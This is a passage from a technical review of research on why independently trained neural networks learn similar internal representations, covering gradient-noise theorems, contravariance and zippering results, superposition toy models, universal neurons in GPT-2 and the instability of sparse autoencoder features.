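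Their theorem holds even if the two networks receive different linear transformations of the inputs, such as the same measurements in different units, and each has its own fixed, invertible linear layers before and after the part that is trained. Every hidden layer in one network still matches every hidden layer in the other.

A network with two inputs and two outputs shows the mechanism. Suppose output i is yᵢ = vᵢxᵢ + noise, where vᵢ is positive, input i has standard deviation sᵢ and the noise has standard deviation tᵢ. The network multiplies xᵢ by aᵢ to get a hidden activation, then by bᵢ to get the output. Any weights with aᵢbᵢ = vᵢ have the lowest possible error, so a large aᵢ with a small bᵢ is as good as the reverse.

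These solutions differ in their gradients. The correction to the first layer is proportional to the input times the error passed back through bᵢ, so a large bᵢ makes it noisy. The correction to the second layer is proportional to the hidden activation times the error, so a large aᵢ makes that one noisy. Apart from a constant factor, the average squared gradient is

X × (t₁²b₁² + t₂²b₂²) + T × (s₁²a₁² + s₂²a₂²)

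where X is the total variance of the inputs and T that of the noise. Minimising this while keeping aᵢbᵢ = vᵢ gives

variance of hidden activation i ∝ vᵢ × sᵢ × tᵢ

Suppose one network receives the second input in metres and another in centimetres. In the centimetre network, s₂ is 100 times as large and v₂ is 1/100 as large, so their product is unchanged. The relative variance of the two components is the same in both networks, whatever their initial weights.

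One of the result's several conditions bears directly on capacity, because it requires the labels to contain noise that the network does not fit. If the error on every example is zero, all the gradients are zero, and the second term no longer favours any solution. The theorem therefore doesn't cover interpolation, however wide the networks are. The noise must also be independent of the inputs.

Weight decay also breaks the match. In the example, it favours weights with the smallest total of aᵢ² + bᵢ², which gives hidden activation i a variance of vᵢsᵢ². Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies this variance by 100. If the two components had equal variance in the first network, the CKA between the networks falls from 1 to about 0.71. So weight decay prevents a shared arrangement here, although it promotes one in neural collapse. Changing the units of an output has a similar effect even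 without weight decay, because it changes both vᵢ and tᵢ. Ziyin and Chuang describe this as an untested prediction.

Besides training with infinitely small steps, they list three other ways to lose the match:

- training stops at a saddle point instead of a minimum
- each network's data have features of their own that affect the labels
- the solution is so sensitive to small changes in the weights that training cannot settle there with its step size

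*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) gives the original proof and reports experiments. The researchers trained two six-layer networks on separately transformed versions of a set of handwritten digits. Every pair of layers came to match almost perfectly, both in linear networks and in networks with tanh neurons. The tanh experiment is only a mild test of nonlinearity, since a tanh neuron is nearly linear when its input is small. Two pretrained vision transformers of different sizes had clearly similar but far from identical representations, and comparing finished models cannot show that gradient noise caused the similarity.

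The theorem also predicts that all the hidden layers within one network match each other. Ziyin and Chuang point out that such layers do little meaningful computation, and that the first and last layers do most of it. Successive layers in practical networks usually compute different things, so the perfect match is probably a limiting case.

### The reply from effective capacity

One defense of the compression explanation is that parameter counts overstate the capacity of all these networks. A network's effective capacity is what it can store or pass on under the training it actually receives. This defense is sound in some cases. Umar and Laio's linear students could use only a small fraction of their parameters to fit data, and Ziyin and Chuang's networks are restricted in the same way. Widening a linear network does not let it store noise if it has many more training examples than inputs.

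The reply works best for the wide networks trained on fresh data. They processed most examples only once, and their agreement weakened when examples repeated. Limited training time plausibly kept them from memorising. But it can't explain the agreement that comes from averaging over neurons, because two untrained wide networks already have nearly the same table of similarities without having stored anything about the data.

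For neural collapse, the answer depends on the kind of capacity. The last hidden layer passes on very little about each picture, so the reply is right about the information that reaches the output. But the layer could have passed on more, so the small number of bits is a result of training rather than a limit that forced the networks to agree. If capacity means how many bits a network can store, the networks that memorised random labels had plenty and still collapsed.

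In deep linear networks, the reply explains only why some noise is left over, not why the hidden layers match. The matching and mismatched solutions compute the same function, and their hidden layers contain the same information about the input. They are equal on any measure of storage or information, so a limit on either cannot select between them.

The reply that these networks have low effective capacity cannot be refuted if agreement itself counts as evidence for it. Two training runs that agree have reached a small part of the range of possible solutions, and one can always attribute this to something, such as weight decay, gradient noise or a short training run. The claim that networks agree when their effective capacity is small would then be true by definition.

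Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of learning should make claims that researchers can check with simple, repeatable measurements. For effective capacity, this means choosing a measure before comparing any representations. One candidate is the number of random labels a network can fit under the same training procedure. By this measure, the networks that collapsed on random labels had a large effective capacity, and the wider ones collapsed further, which is the opposite of what the reply predicts.

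Another test is to change a constraint's form while holding its strength fixed. When Zhao and colleagues shifted a fixed amount of weight decay from AdamW's form to Adam's, the last layer moved closer to the shared arrangement. Similarly, weight decay and gradient noise both narrow the choice of solutions in a deep linear network, but only gradient noise gives matching representations when the inputs come in different units. A constraint produces agreement if it leads every network to the same solution, which does not depend on its strength alone.

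## Networks only just large enough for a hard task

The contravariance principle suggests another measure of effective capacity: the number of neurons in a layer compared with the number the task requires.

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed a principle to explain when a trained network should resemble a brain that performs the same task. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. The harder task then has fewer solutions, so they expect any two of its solutions to be more alike. For example, many kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories. They add in a footnote that keeping a network small also reduces the number of possible solutions, and that their approach should work best with networks just large enough for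 the task.

Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, but that is true only of its claim about the number of solutions. Suppose five solutions lie at positions 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on a line, and a harder task rules out the middle three. The average distance between two solutions rises from 4.4 to 10. So whether hard tasks make networks more alike depends on which solutions the tasks rule out.

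### Why a kink identifies a neuron

Yamins and Nayebi turned part of the principle into theorems. They compared the total input that each neuron in a layer receives before its nonlinearity. Two layers are weakly similar if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) converts one network's total inputs into the other's without losing information. They are strongly similar if each neuron in one network is a rescaled copy of a neuron in the other. Rotating a layer preserves weak similarity but usually destroys strong similarity.

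A ReLU neuron's output has a kink where its total input crosses zero. Yamins and Nayebi count a neuron as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of this kink, the next layer gives its output some weight, and no other neuron has its kink in the same place. Their first theorem is that if two networks are exactly weakly similar at two successive layers, every used neuron in the earlier layer of one network has a rescaled copy in the other.

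The reason is that an affine map cannot turn a straight path into a bent one. Suppose network A has two neurons with total inputs z₁ and z₂, while network B's neurons receive z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. These layers are weakly similar, because each pair of numbers determines the other. Let z₁ rise from −1 to 1 while z₂ stays at 2. Network A's first neuron switches on halfway, so the path of its next layer bends there. In network B, one neuron stays on throughout (its total input rises from 1 to 3) and the other stays off (−3 to −1), so the path of its next layer is straight. The two next layers therefore can't be weakly similar. When two networks' next layers are weakly similar, their paths must bend in the same places. Bends occur where a neuron's total input is zero, and two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other.

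The theorem becomes a statement about capacity through a number m. This is the smallest number of used neurons in the layer with which any network of the given design can reach a given loss. A network that reaches that loss has at least m used neurons, so

share of neurons with a counterpart ≥ m / layer width

If a task needs m = 60 neurons, the guaranteed share is 94% at width 64 and 12% at width 512. Requiring a lower loss can raise m but never reduce it, so the guarantee is at least as strong for better networks of the same width.

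Wide networks could still have similar representations, even though the guarantee is weaker at width 512. If a network of that width used 400 of its neurons, all 400 would have counterparts, or 78% of the layer. But the theorem assumes weak similarity at two layers, so it cannot explain why two networks would be weakly similar.

### From the last layer back to the first

The second theorem addresses that gap. Its proof starts from two networks that are weakly similar at their last layer and works backwards. The last layer of each is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, so the two networks give two ways of writing the same function. If neither sum contains a redundant neuron, the two sums almost always have the same terms, and the neurons one layer earlier must match. The same argument then applies to the layer before that. Yamins and Nayebi call this process zippering, and they call layers without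 redundant neurons minimal.

"Almost always" allows for exceptions, such as a group of layers that together change nothing. One network could have such a group near its input and another network could have one near its output, so their middle layers would differ. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the exceptions among minimal networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible parameters. However, training doesn't sample that space evenly, and they leave open whether it could favour the exceptions. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) also notes that in some networks, reordering and rescaling neurons are the only parameter changes that preserve the function, while other networks allow further, hidden ones.

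Real networks are never exactly similar, so Yamins and Nayebi also derive approximate versions. For zippering, the share of neurons that match with accuracy θ or better, k layers before the last, is at least

1 − e² × (L₁ × … × L_k)² / ((1 − θ)² × layer width)

where e is the mismatch at the last layer and each L is the most that one step back can magnify it. Suppose each step can double the mismatch, the layer has 64 neurons, and we want 90% of them to match with an accuracy of 0.9. One layer back, e can be as large as 0.13. Five layers back, it must be below 0.008. Yamins and Nayebi did not calculate the constants for any real design, so nobody can yet say whether the bound guarantees anything for a practical network.

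Yamins and Nayebi report no new experiments on this but reproduce one by Thobani and colleagues, who trained networks similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier, from different random starts. A linear map predicted one network's activations from another's well before each nonlinearity (a ReLU) and much less well after it, but the fit recovered at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi infer that the next layer discards whatever is peculiar to each run. The drop also shows how far these networks are from the ideal case, in which every neuron's total input would be a positive multiple of its counterpart's and the match would survive the ReLU.

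In transformers, the theorems cover the neurons inside each block, which have nonlinearities with kinks (or smooth bends). Each block adds its result to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that passes through the whole network. Weak similarity can spread backwards along this stream, but its individual coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own, so nothing forces them to match. Yamins and Nayebi think Kapoor and colleagues missed matching units in vision transformers because they looked in the residual stream.

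### A test on recurrent networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the contravariance principle on 3,400 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry their activations from each step to the next. In one of the four tasks, the network had to remember the last signal it received on each of several channels. The researchers made the tasks harder mainly by adding channels, and trained 50 networks from different random starts on each version until all reached a similar error.

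On harder tasks, the networks' activity evolved over time in more similar ways, as the principle predicts, but their weights differed more. The layers had 128 neurons at every difficulty level, so the harder versions presumably needed a larger share of them.

Two other results fit the principle less well. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the networks' width and used a special scaling to hold constant how much their features changed during training. Wider networks were more similar to each other in both activity and weights, even though the same task should need a smaller share of a wider layer. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, which gives only a minimum, but it is evidence against the advice to use networks just large enough for the task. In the other experiment, they kept the task fixed and made the features change more during training, and activity again became more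 similar across networks. The task had the same solutions as before, so the added similarity must come from which solutions training reached. Harder tasks also made features change more, which could account for part of their effect.

Penalties that favoured sparse or low-rank weights also made the networks more similar. This fits the compression explanation better, because both penalties limit the weights' complexity. However, these findings concern how activity changes over time. When Huang and colleagues used a correlation measure to compare the representations, the four factors did not have the same effects. The experiment therefore gives weaker support to the compression explanation of shared representations than its main result suggests.

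Recurrent networks may also develop similar representations because of how people usually train them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training networks one after another on standard neuroscience tasks, penalizing each new network whenever a linear map could predict its activity from that of earlier ones. The later networks still solved the tasks, but with different representations, so the tasks allowed more solutions than ordinary training would reveal. Some of these networks also did better than ordinary ones under difficult new conditions.

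### How much of a layer a task needs

Yamins and Nayebi did not measure m for any practical network, but they expect it to be a moderate or large share of the layer width. One reason they give is that larger language models continue to reach lower losses, so the added capacity must be useful.

This argument has some merit. If the best network with 3,000 neurons in a layer can't reach the loss of one with 4,000, then m is above 3,000 for that loss, and the guarantee for the wider network is above 75%. But m depends on the best possible network, and published losses come from networks that training found, which may not be the best. Developers also usually train larger models on more data, which lowers the loss by itself.

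Some networks clearly aren't minimal. Nguyen and colleagues could remove several layers from large image classifiers with little loss of accuracy. The networks Vyas and colleagues studied stopped improving beyond a certain width but still agreed with each other. Chance differences average out over many neurons, which can explain this agreement without m. Yamins and Nayebi propose measuring m by removing neurons or retraining with narrower layers.

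### Nearly equal outputs, different representations

Even in minimal networks, zippering starts from last layers that are already similar, and good performance doesn't guarantee that similarity. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that on hard enough tasks, performance alone forces neurons to match, which is more than their theorems prove. Nielsen and colleagues show where the inference from good performance to similar representations can fail.

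Most classifiers, and language models such as GPT-3, represent each input x as a vector f(x) and each possible answer y as a vector g(y), and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). For a language model, the answers are the possible next tokens. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, an invertible linear map relates their representations. This is not guaranteed if the probabilities are only nearly equal.

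Suppose that for a picture of a cat, one model gives cat a probability of 0.99, dog 0.009 and lorry 0.001, and another swaps the last two. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between distributions, is only 0.018 because it weights each answer by its probability. If both models become more confident, so that dog and lorry share only 0.001 in the same proportions as before, the divergence falls to 0.0018, even though one model still places the picture nearer to dogs and the other nearer to lorries.

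Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models on this pattern by rearranging the clusters of inputs in one model and lengthening the answer vectors in both. As the vectors grew from length 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between the representations, under a measure that ignores any linear map, never exceeded 0.001.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, two classifiers with two-dimensional representations had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The correlation between the two representations was 0.55. This pair is good evidence that models can perform equally well with different representations, but poor evidence about models with nearly equal outputs, because the divergence between the two was about 1.1, larger than for any of the constructed pairs.

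A stricter distance does rule out such cases. Nielsen and colleagues rescale each model's log-probabilities and measure how much the difference between the models varies across inputs and across answers. Unlikely answers count as much as likely ones, so swapping dog and lorry makes a large difference however confident the models are. They prove that

dissimilarity of representations ≤ 2 × (number of dimensions) × distance

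The dissimilarity measure ignores only differences due to linear maps that leave the outputs unchanged. For two-dimensional representations, the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.25, but the distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55. For 1,000 dimensions, the distance would have to be below 0.0005. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which kind of closeness matters than for predicting how similar real models will be.

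*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) derives a related bound from the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. It also gives an example of the reverse failure, in which two models label the same inputs differently even though their representations are rotations of each other.

### Every solution of a two-layer linear network

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much representations can vary between linear networks with one hidden layer that fit their training data equally well. They found every pair of weight matrices, W₁ into the hidden layer and W₂ out of it, that reaches the lowest possible training error. The result doesn't depend on the training method. It requires only that the hidden layer, unlike that of the autoencoders discussed earlier, is at least as wide as the input or the output,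 whichever is narrower.

Most of these solutions allow almost any hidden representation. In one example, the network received a random code for each item and had to output the item's place in a hierarchy of categories. Braun and colleagues found weights that solved this task perfectly while the items' hidden activations traced the outline of an elephant.

Each of two further conditions makes the table of similarities between inputs unique:

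- The weights are as small as possible, meaning that ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² is at its minimum.
- The hidden activations and output weights are as small as possible, meaning that ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² is at its minimum, where X holds the inputs.

Two networks that meet the same condition differ only by a rotation or reflection, so their CKA is 1. But the two conditions generally give different tables. In the family-tree task, minimising activations gave a table that followed the tree, while minimising weights gave one that mixed the tree with the random input codes. The two conditions give the same table when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

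Braun and colleagues found that resistance to noise in the weights narrows the choice in this way, whereas accuracy on new examples and resistance to noise in the inputs do not. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has to multiply its input by 4. It could use weights of 2 and 2, or 8 and 0.5. If each weight is off by about 0.1, the average squared error for an input of 1 is about 0.08 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. Training methods that favour robust weights would therefore tend to bring networks to the same arrangement, much as gradient noise does in the theory of Ziyin and Chuang.

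A narrow layer can make networks' representations more similar by excluding inputs the task doesn't need. Suppose a network receives three independent inputs of equal variance, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and has to output only x₁ and x₂. With two hidden neurons, the hidden layer must be an invertible mixture of x₁ and x₂, with no room for x₃. Any two such networks can predict each other's activations perfectly by a linear map. With three hidden neurons, one network might also carry 10x₃ in a neuron that the output ignores. Its activations still perfectly predict those of a network without x₃, but the reverse prediction captures only 2% of the variance.

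In this example, limited width forces both networks to keep the same information, as the compression explanation predicts. As with the autoencoders, the limited width doesn't determine how strongly the layer represents each component. The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi can't narrow this down, because linear neurons have no kinks, so m is zero.

### Which assumptions reconcile the results

The theorems and the counterexamples are compatible because they apply under different conditions. The models of Nielsen and colleagues perform equally well, or assign nearly the same probabilities to likely answers. The models of Braun and colleagues give the same outputs on the training data. Zippering requires more than either, because the last layers must match across a continuous range of inputs and no neuron may be redundant.

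An example in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* shows why the range of inputs matters. The task, XOR, is to output 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A single hidden ReLU neuron can't do this, but two can. Gradient descent found six different two-neuron solutions, which fell into two families with nearly uncorrelated similarity tables, even though every network had the minimum number of neurons.

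One simple solution has the hidden neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and adds them. Another has ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and subtracts twice the second from the first. The first network's hidden layer represents (0, 0) and (1, 1) identically, while the second's does the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the CKA between the two layers is about 0.04. The networks' outputs match on the task's four inputs but can differ elsewhere. At (0.5, 0.5), the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. A harder task that specified the answer there would rule out at least one of them, as the contravariance principle predicts.

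Networks that compute the same function on every input can still have different representations. According to *Parameter Symmetries*, the known ways of changing a network with one hidden layer while preserving its function can only add features that don't affect the output, duplicate features, or rescale them. Having no spare neurons generally prevents the first two. Features can still be rescaled in ReLU networks of any width, so two networks whose neurons match one for one can differ in the strengths of those neurons and have a low CKA. Under suitable conditions, choosing the smallest weights also prevents rescaling, and each feature then counts in the similarity table according to how much it contributes to the function.

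Limited width therefore excludes features the task doesn't need. It doesn't ensure that two networks compute the same function, and it doesn't determine the strengths of the features they share. Minimizing the weights can also exclude unneeded features. In the example with three inputs, the solution with the smallest weights leaves out x₃ however wide the hidden layer is.

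## Toy networks with more features than dimensions

A layer just wide enough for its task has no room for features the task doesn't need, which can make two networks more alike. If the layer is narrower still, it has fewer neurons than the task has useful features, and two networks can differ in a new way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied these narrower layers in networks small enough to draw on paper.

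### Dropping features or overlapping them

The network receives n features and has to reproduce them through a hidden layer of m neurons, where m is smaller than n. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Features that are usually zero are called sparse, and those that are usually active are called dense. A floppy ear is a sparse feature of photographs, since most photographs don't contain one.

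The hidden layer h is linear. The same weights W, a bias b for each feature and a ReLU then turn it into a reconstruction x′:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance Iᵢ:

loss = average over inputs of Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Column i of W is the direction in the hidden layer that represents feature i. Features with perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other, but a layer with m neurons has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. The network must either drop the other features or let some directions overlap, which is called superposition.

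Suppose two equally important features share one hidden neuron. The network can give the neuron to one feature and always guess the average for the other. Or it can give them weights of 1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, the neuron's value is positive, so the first output is correct and the ReLU sets the second to zero. Errors occur only when both features are active and partly cancel. If each is active with probability p, the expected errors are

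- p/3 − p²/4 if the network drops one feature
- p²/3 if it stores both in opposite directions

Storing both features gives a lower error whenever p is below 4/7. The error is about 19 times smaller at p = 0.05, but 4 times larger when the features are always active.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 hidden neurons. When the features were dense, they competed for neurons as components compete for bits under water-filling, and the network kept only the five most important. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them in superposition, first as opposite pairs and then in more complicated shapes. Without the final ReLU, the network kept only the top five at every level of sparsity.

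### Twelve ways to order a pentagon

When a network has two hidden neurons and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the five feature directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. When one feature is active, its two neighbours receive about 0.31 times its value and the other two receive about −0.81 times its value. The ReLU removes the negative signals, and a small negative bias reduces the positive ones.

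The loss doesn't depend on which feature sits at which corner. There are 120 ways to assign five features to five corners, or 12 if rotations and reflections count as the same order. Suppose network A has the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and network B has 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Feature 1 lies next to features 2 and 5 in A, but next to 3 and 4 in B, and no two features are neighbours in both networks. In about 98% of inputs at most one feature is active. For these, A and B reproduce the input equally well and differ only in which two other outputs receive a weak false signal.

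Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived a formula for the CKA between two such layers. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then for a large number of inputs

CKA ≈ ⟨G_A, G_B⟩ / (‖G_A‖ · ‖G_B‖), where G = WᵀW

G lists how much each pair of feature directions overlaps, and ⟨G_A, G_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. For two pentagons, the formula reduces to the number of neighbouring pairs they share, divided by five.

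| Neighbouring pairs in common | Number of orders | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If all orders are equally likely, two networks match with probability 1/12, and their average CKA is 0.5. The share of variance that a linear map explains is the same as the CKA here, because both equal the number of common pairs divided by five. Networks A and B store the same five features, but a linear map can't predict anything about one hidden layer from the other. The autoencoders in the rate-distortion section also stored the same information in different formats, but a linear map could convert one format into the other.

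With five hidden neurons, all the directions can be perpendicular, and the CKA is 1. Four neurons are also enough for the networks to match, because five directions can then all be equally far apart, which Elhage and colleagues consider the best arrangement for equally important sparse features. In this example, a shortage of dimensions makes the networks differ, which is the opposite of what the compression explanation predicts. However, both networks keep all five features and differ only in how they arrange them.

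The effect grows as the layer gets more crowded. Liu and colleagues show that if two networks store the same n features in unrelated random directions in m dimensions, their CKA is roughly m/(m + n). For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is about 0.09. In simulations, two networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair was more compressed. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why larger models appear more similar, since they have more dimensions and need less overlap. Measured similarity could then rise with size even if small and large models stored the same features.

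### Importance and correlation

The 12 orders are tied because the features are interchangeable, but real features differ in importance and frequency. Changing one feature isn't enough to break the tie. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features more frequent, the other directions moved away from it and the pentagon stretched, but the other four features remained interchangeable, so the 12 orders are still equally good. When they made that feature rare enough, the network dropped it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. Two networks would drop the same feature but could pair the other four in any of three ways.

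If all five features differ, one order will usually have the lowest loss, but training may not find it. Elhage and colleagues had to train their two-neuron networks several times and keep the best result, because gradient descent often settled on a worse arrangement.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of similar toy networks from different starting weights. The networks stored 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and the most important feature counted about nine times as much as the least important. With 8 neurons, the two networks had few stored features in common. They agreed on what to store only with 32, when both stored nearly all 64. Even then they spread the features over their neurons differently, and almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.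 So a strict limit on width did not lead both networks to keep the same most important features, contrary to what water-filling would suggest.

Correlations between features have a stronger effect on the arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found that networks give features that occur together perpendicular directions if there is room, and neighbouring directions if there isn't. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions. With six features in three correlated pairs and two neurons, the network arranged the features in a hexagon, with the two members of each pair side by side. Keeping each pair together reduces the number of possible orders around the hexagon from 60 to 8, counting rotations and reflections as the same order.

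*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) directly tests whether correlations between features make networks arrange those features similarly. For each pattern of correlation, the researchers trained ten networks from different starting weights and compared the angles between their features. With six features in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' angles was 0.18 when the features were independent, 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when correlations linked all of them. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

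Features of real text are strongly correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to store which words occur in passages from the internet. The networks arranged words by which ones occur together, so that overlaps between active features helped the reconstruction instead of disturbing it. This produced clusters of related words and circular patterns like those in real language models, especially when training included weight decay. In such cases, networks agree because their data have the same correlations, which supports shared data more than limited capacity as the explanation.

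It is unclear how far the exact shapes carry over to real models. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat polygons are partly specific to their toy network. The 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a different training objective can replace several small shapes with one large block, and that some concepts in language models lie along curves or take up several dimensions.

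### From storing examples to storing features

Elhage and colleagues gave their networks unlimited data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same kind of network on fixed sets of examples. Each example had 10,000 possible features, about ten of which were active. The network's hidden layer had two neurons.

On small training sets, the network stored examples. The feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden activations of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. On large sets, starting at about 5,000 examples in the main experiment, the network stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. At sizes in between, the arrangement was messy and test error peaked, as in double descent. The data contained no noise, but two neurons can't represent 10,000 features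 without error, and Henighan and colleagues think this unavoidable reconstruction error plays the same role as noise.

This looks like the transition that the compression explanation predicts, in which a network stops storing individual examples when there are too many to fit. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose comments appear with the paper, tested that explanation. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, so if networks switch to features because they run out of room for examples, stronger weight decay should make them switch sooner. Jermyn found no such effect. Networks switched once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, however sparse the features were, which suggests that they needed enough examples to tell the features apart. But weight decay is an indirect way to vary capacity, and the pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden neurons.

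Two networks that both store features may not store the same ones. All 10,000 features were equally important, so nothing in the source favours any particular five features. Two random sets of five would almost never share even one. A sample of 10,000 examples contains each feature about ten times, give or take three, so networks trained on separate samples would presumably store different ones. Henighan and colleagues did not compare pairs of networks, but their set-up illustrates that networks can learn general features without agreeing on them. The noisy linear students discussed earlier both generalised and agreed, because each had room for the whole rule.

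Duplicated examples are another source of difference. When one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000, Jermyn's network stored it alongside four features and left out the fifth feature.

### Individual neurons across training runs

If real language models use superposition, individual neurons should rarely match between training runs, even when the models have learned the same features. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five models that differed only in their random seeds, all versions of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, and counted a neuron as universal if the difference averaged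 more than 0.5 across the other models.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3%, passed the cut-off. The share was similar in Pythia-160m and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, but these shares are far below what Yamins and Nayebi's theorem would guarantee for networks that match closely from layer to layer and need most of their neurons.

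The universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, to medical text, or when the previous token is a comma. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally respond very strongly, as expected if each represents a single sparse feature. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which also compares five GPT-2 models, reports that universal neurons appear early in training, that over 80% remain universal from one checkpoint to the next, and that removing them makes the models' predictions significantly worse.

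The other 95% or more of neurons could reflect different features or the same features in different arrangements. A count of matching neurons can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers need a way to separate the features first.

### Disagreement between the tools

Researchers usually look for a model's features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers treat each direction as a feature. But two autoencoders may learn different lists for the same model.

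Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, and counted a feature as shared if pairing by input weights and pairing by output weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Among nine autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-160m, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

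Later studies varied the conditions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for lists of different lengths, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counts two features as a match only if each is the other's closest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens with others trained on less data.

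| What varied | What the study compared | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's seed | Neurons in GPT-2 medium (Gurnee and colleagues) | 1.3% |
| Autoencoder's seed | 32,768 features in Pythia-160m (Paulo and Belrose) | 42% |
| Autoencoder's seed | About 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | 30% |
| Autoencoder's seed | 16,384 features in GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 52% reappeared in at least 95% of other runs |
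| Autoencoder's seed | Lists of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 features (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*) | 92%, 87% and 54.5% |
| Autoencoder's seed | Features in Gemma 3 (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*) | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder's training data | 5 million and 50 million tokens, Gemma 2 2B (Ghosh and colleagues) | 2% and 29% |

In every row but the first, both sides of the comparison use the same language model, so the disagreement comes entirely from the autoencoders. If researchers trained one autoencoder on each of two models and found that 30% of the features matched, they couldn't conclude from this that the models differ, because two autoencoders trained on a single model may match no better.

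The shares of matching features range from 2% to 92%, so none of them measures a fixed property of a language model. The matching rule probably explains little of this range. Gerasimov and colleagues found that pairing features one to one gave nearly the same result as taking each feature's closest match, and so did Paulo and Belrose. Longer feature lists match less well, and so do lists learned from less data. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, although only 2% of its features matched.

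The stability of features also depends on the kind of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used one that keeps a fixed number of features active for each token. In an older kind, which penalises the total activity instead, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable. But it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the fixed-number kind.

About 10% of the features in the main experiment reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. These unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them did much less damage than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. As a group, however, they occupied nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. The researchers reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which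 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but divided the plane differently each time. Some disagreement between autoencoders may therefore arise, like the pentagon's 12 orders, because several features share too few dimensions for the data to determine a single solution.

Stability depends on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the features still scored well, so a plausible description is weak evidence that a feature is real.

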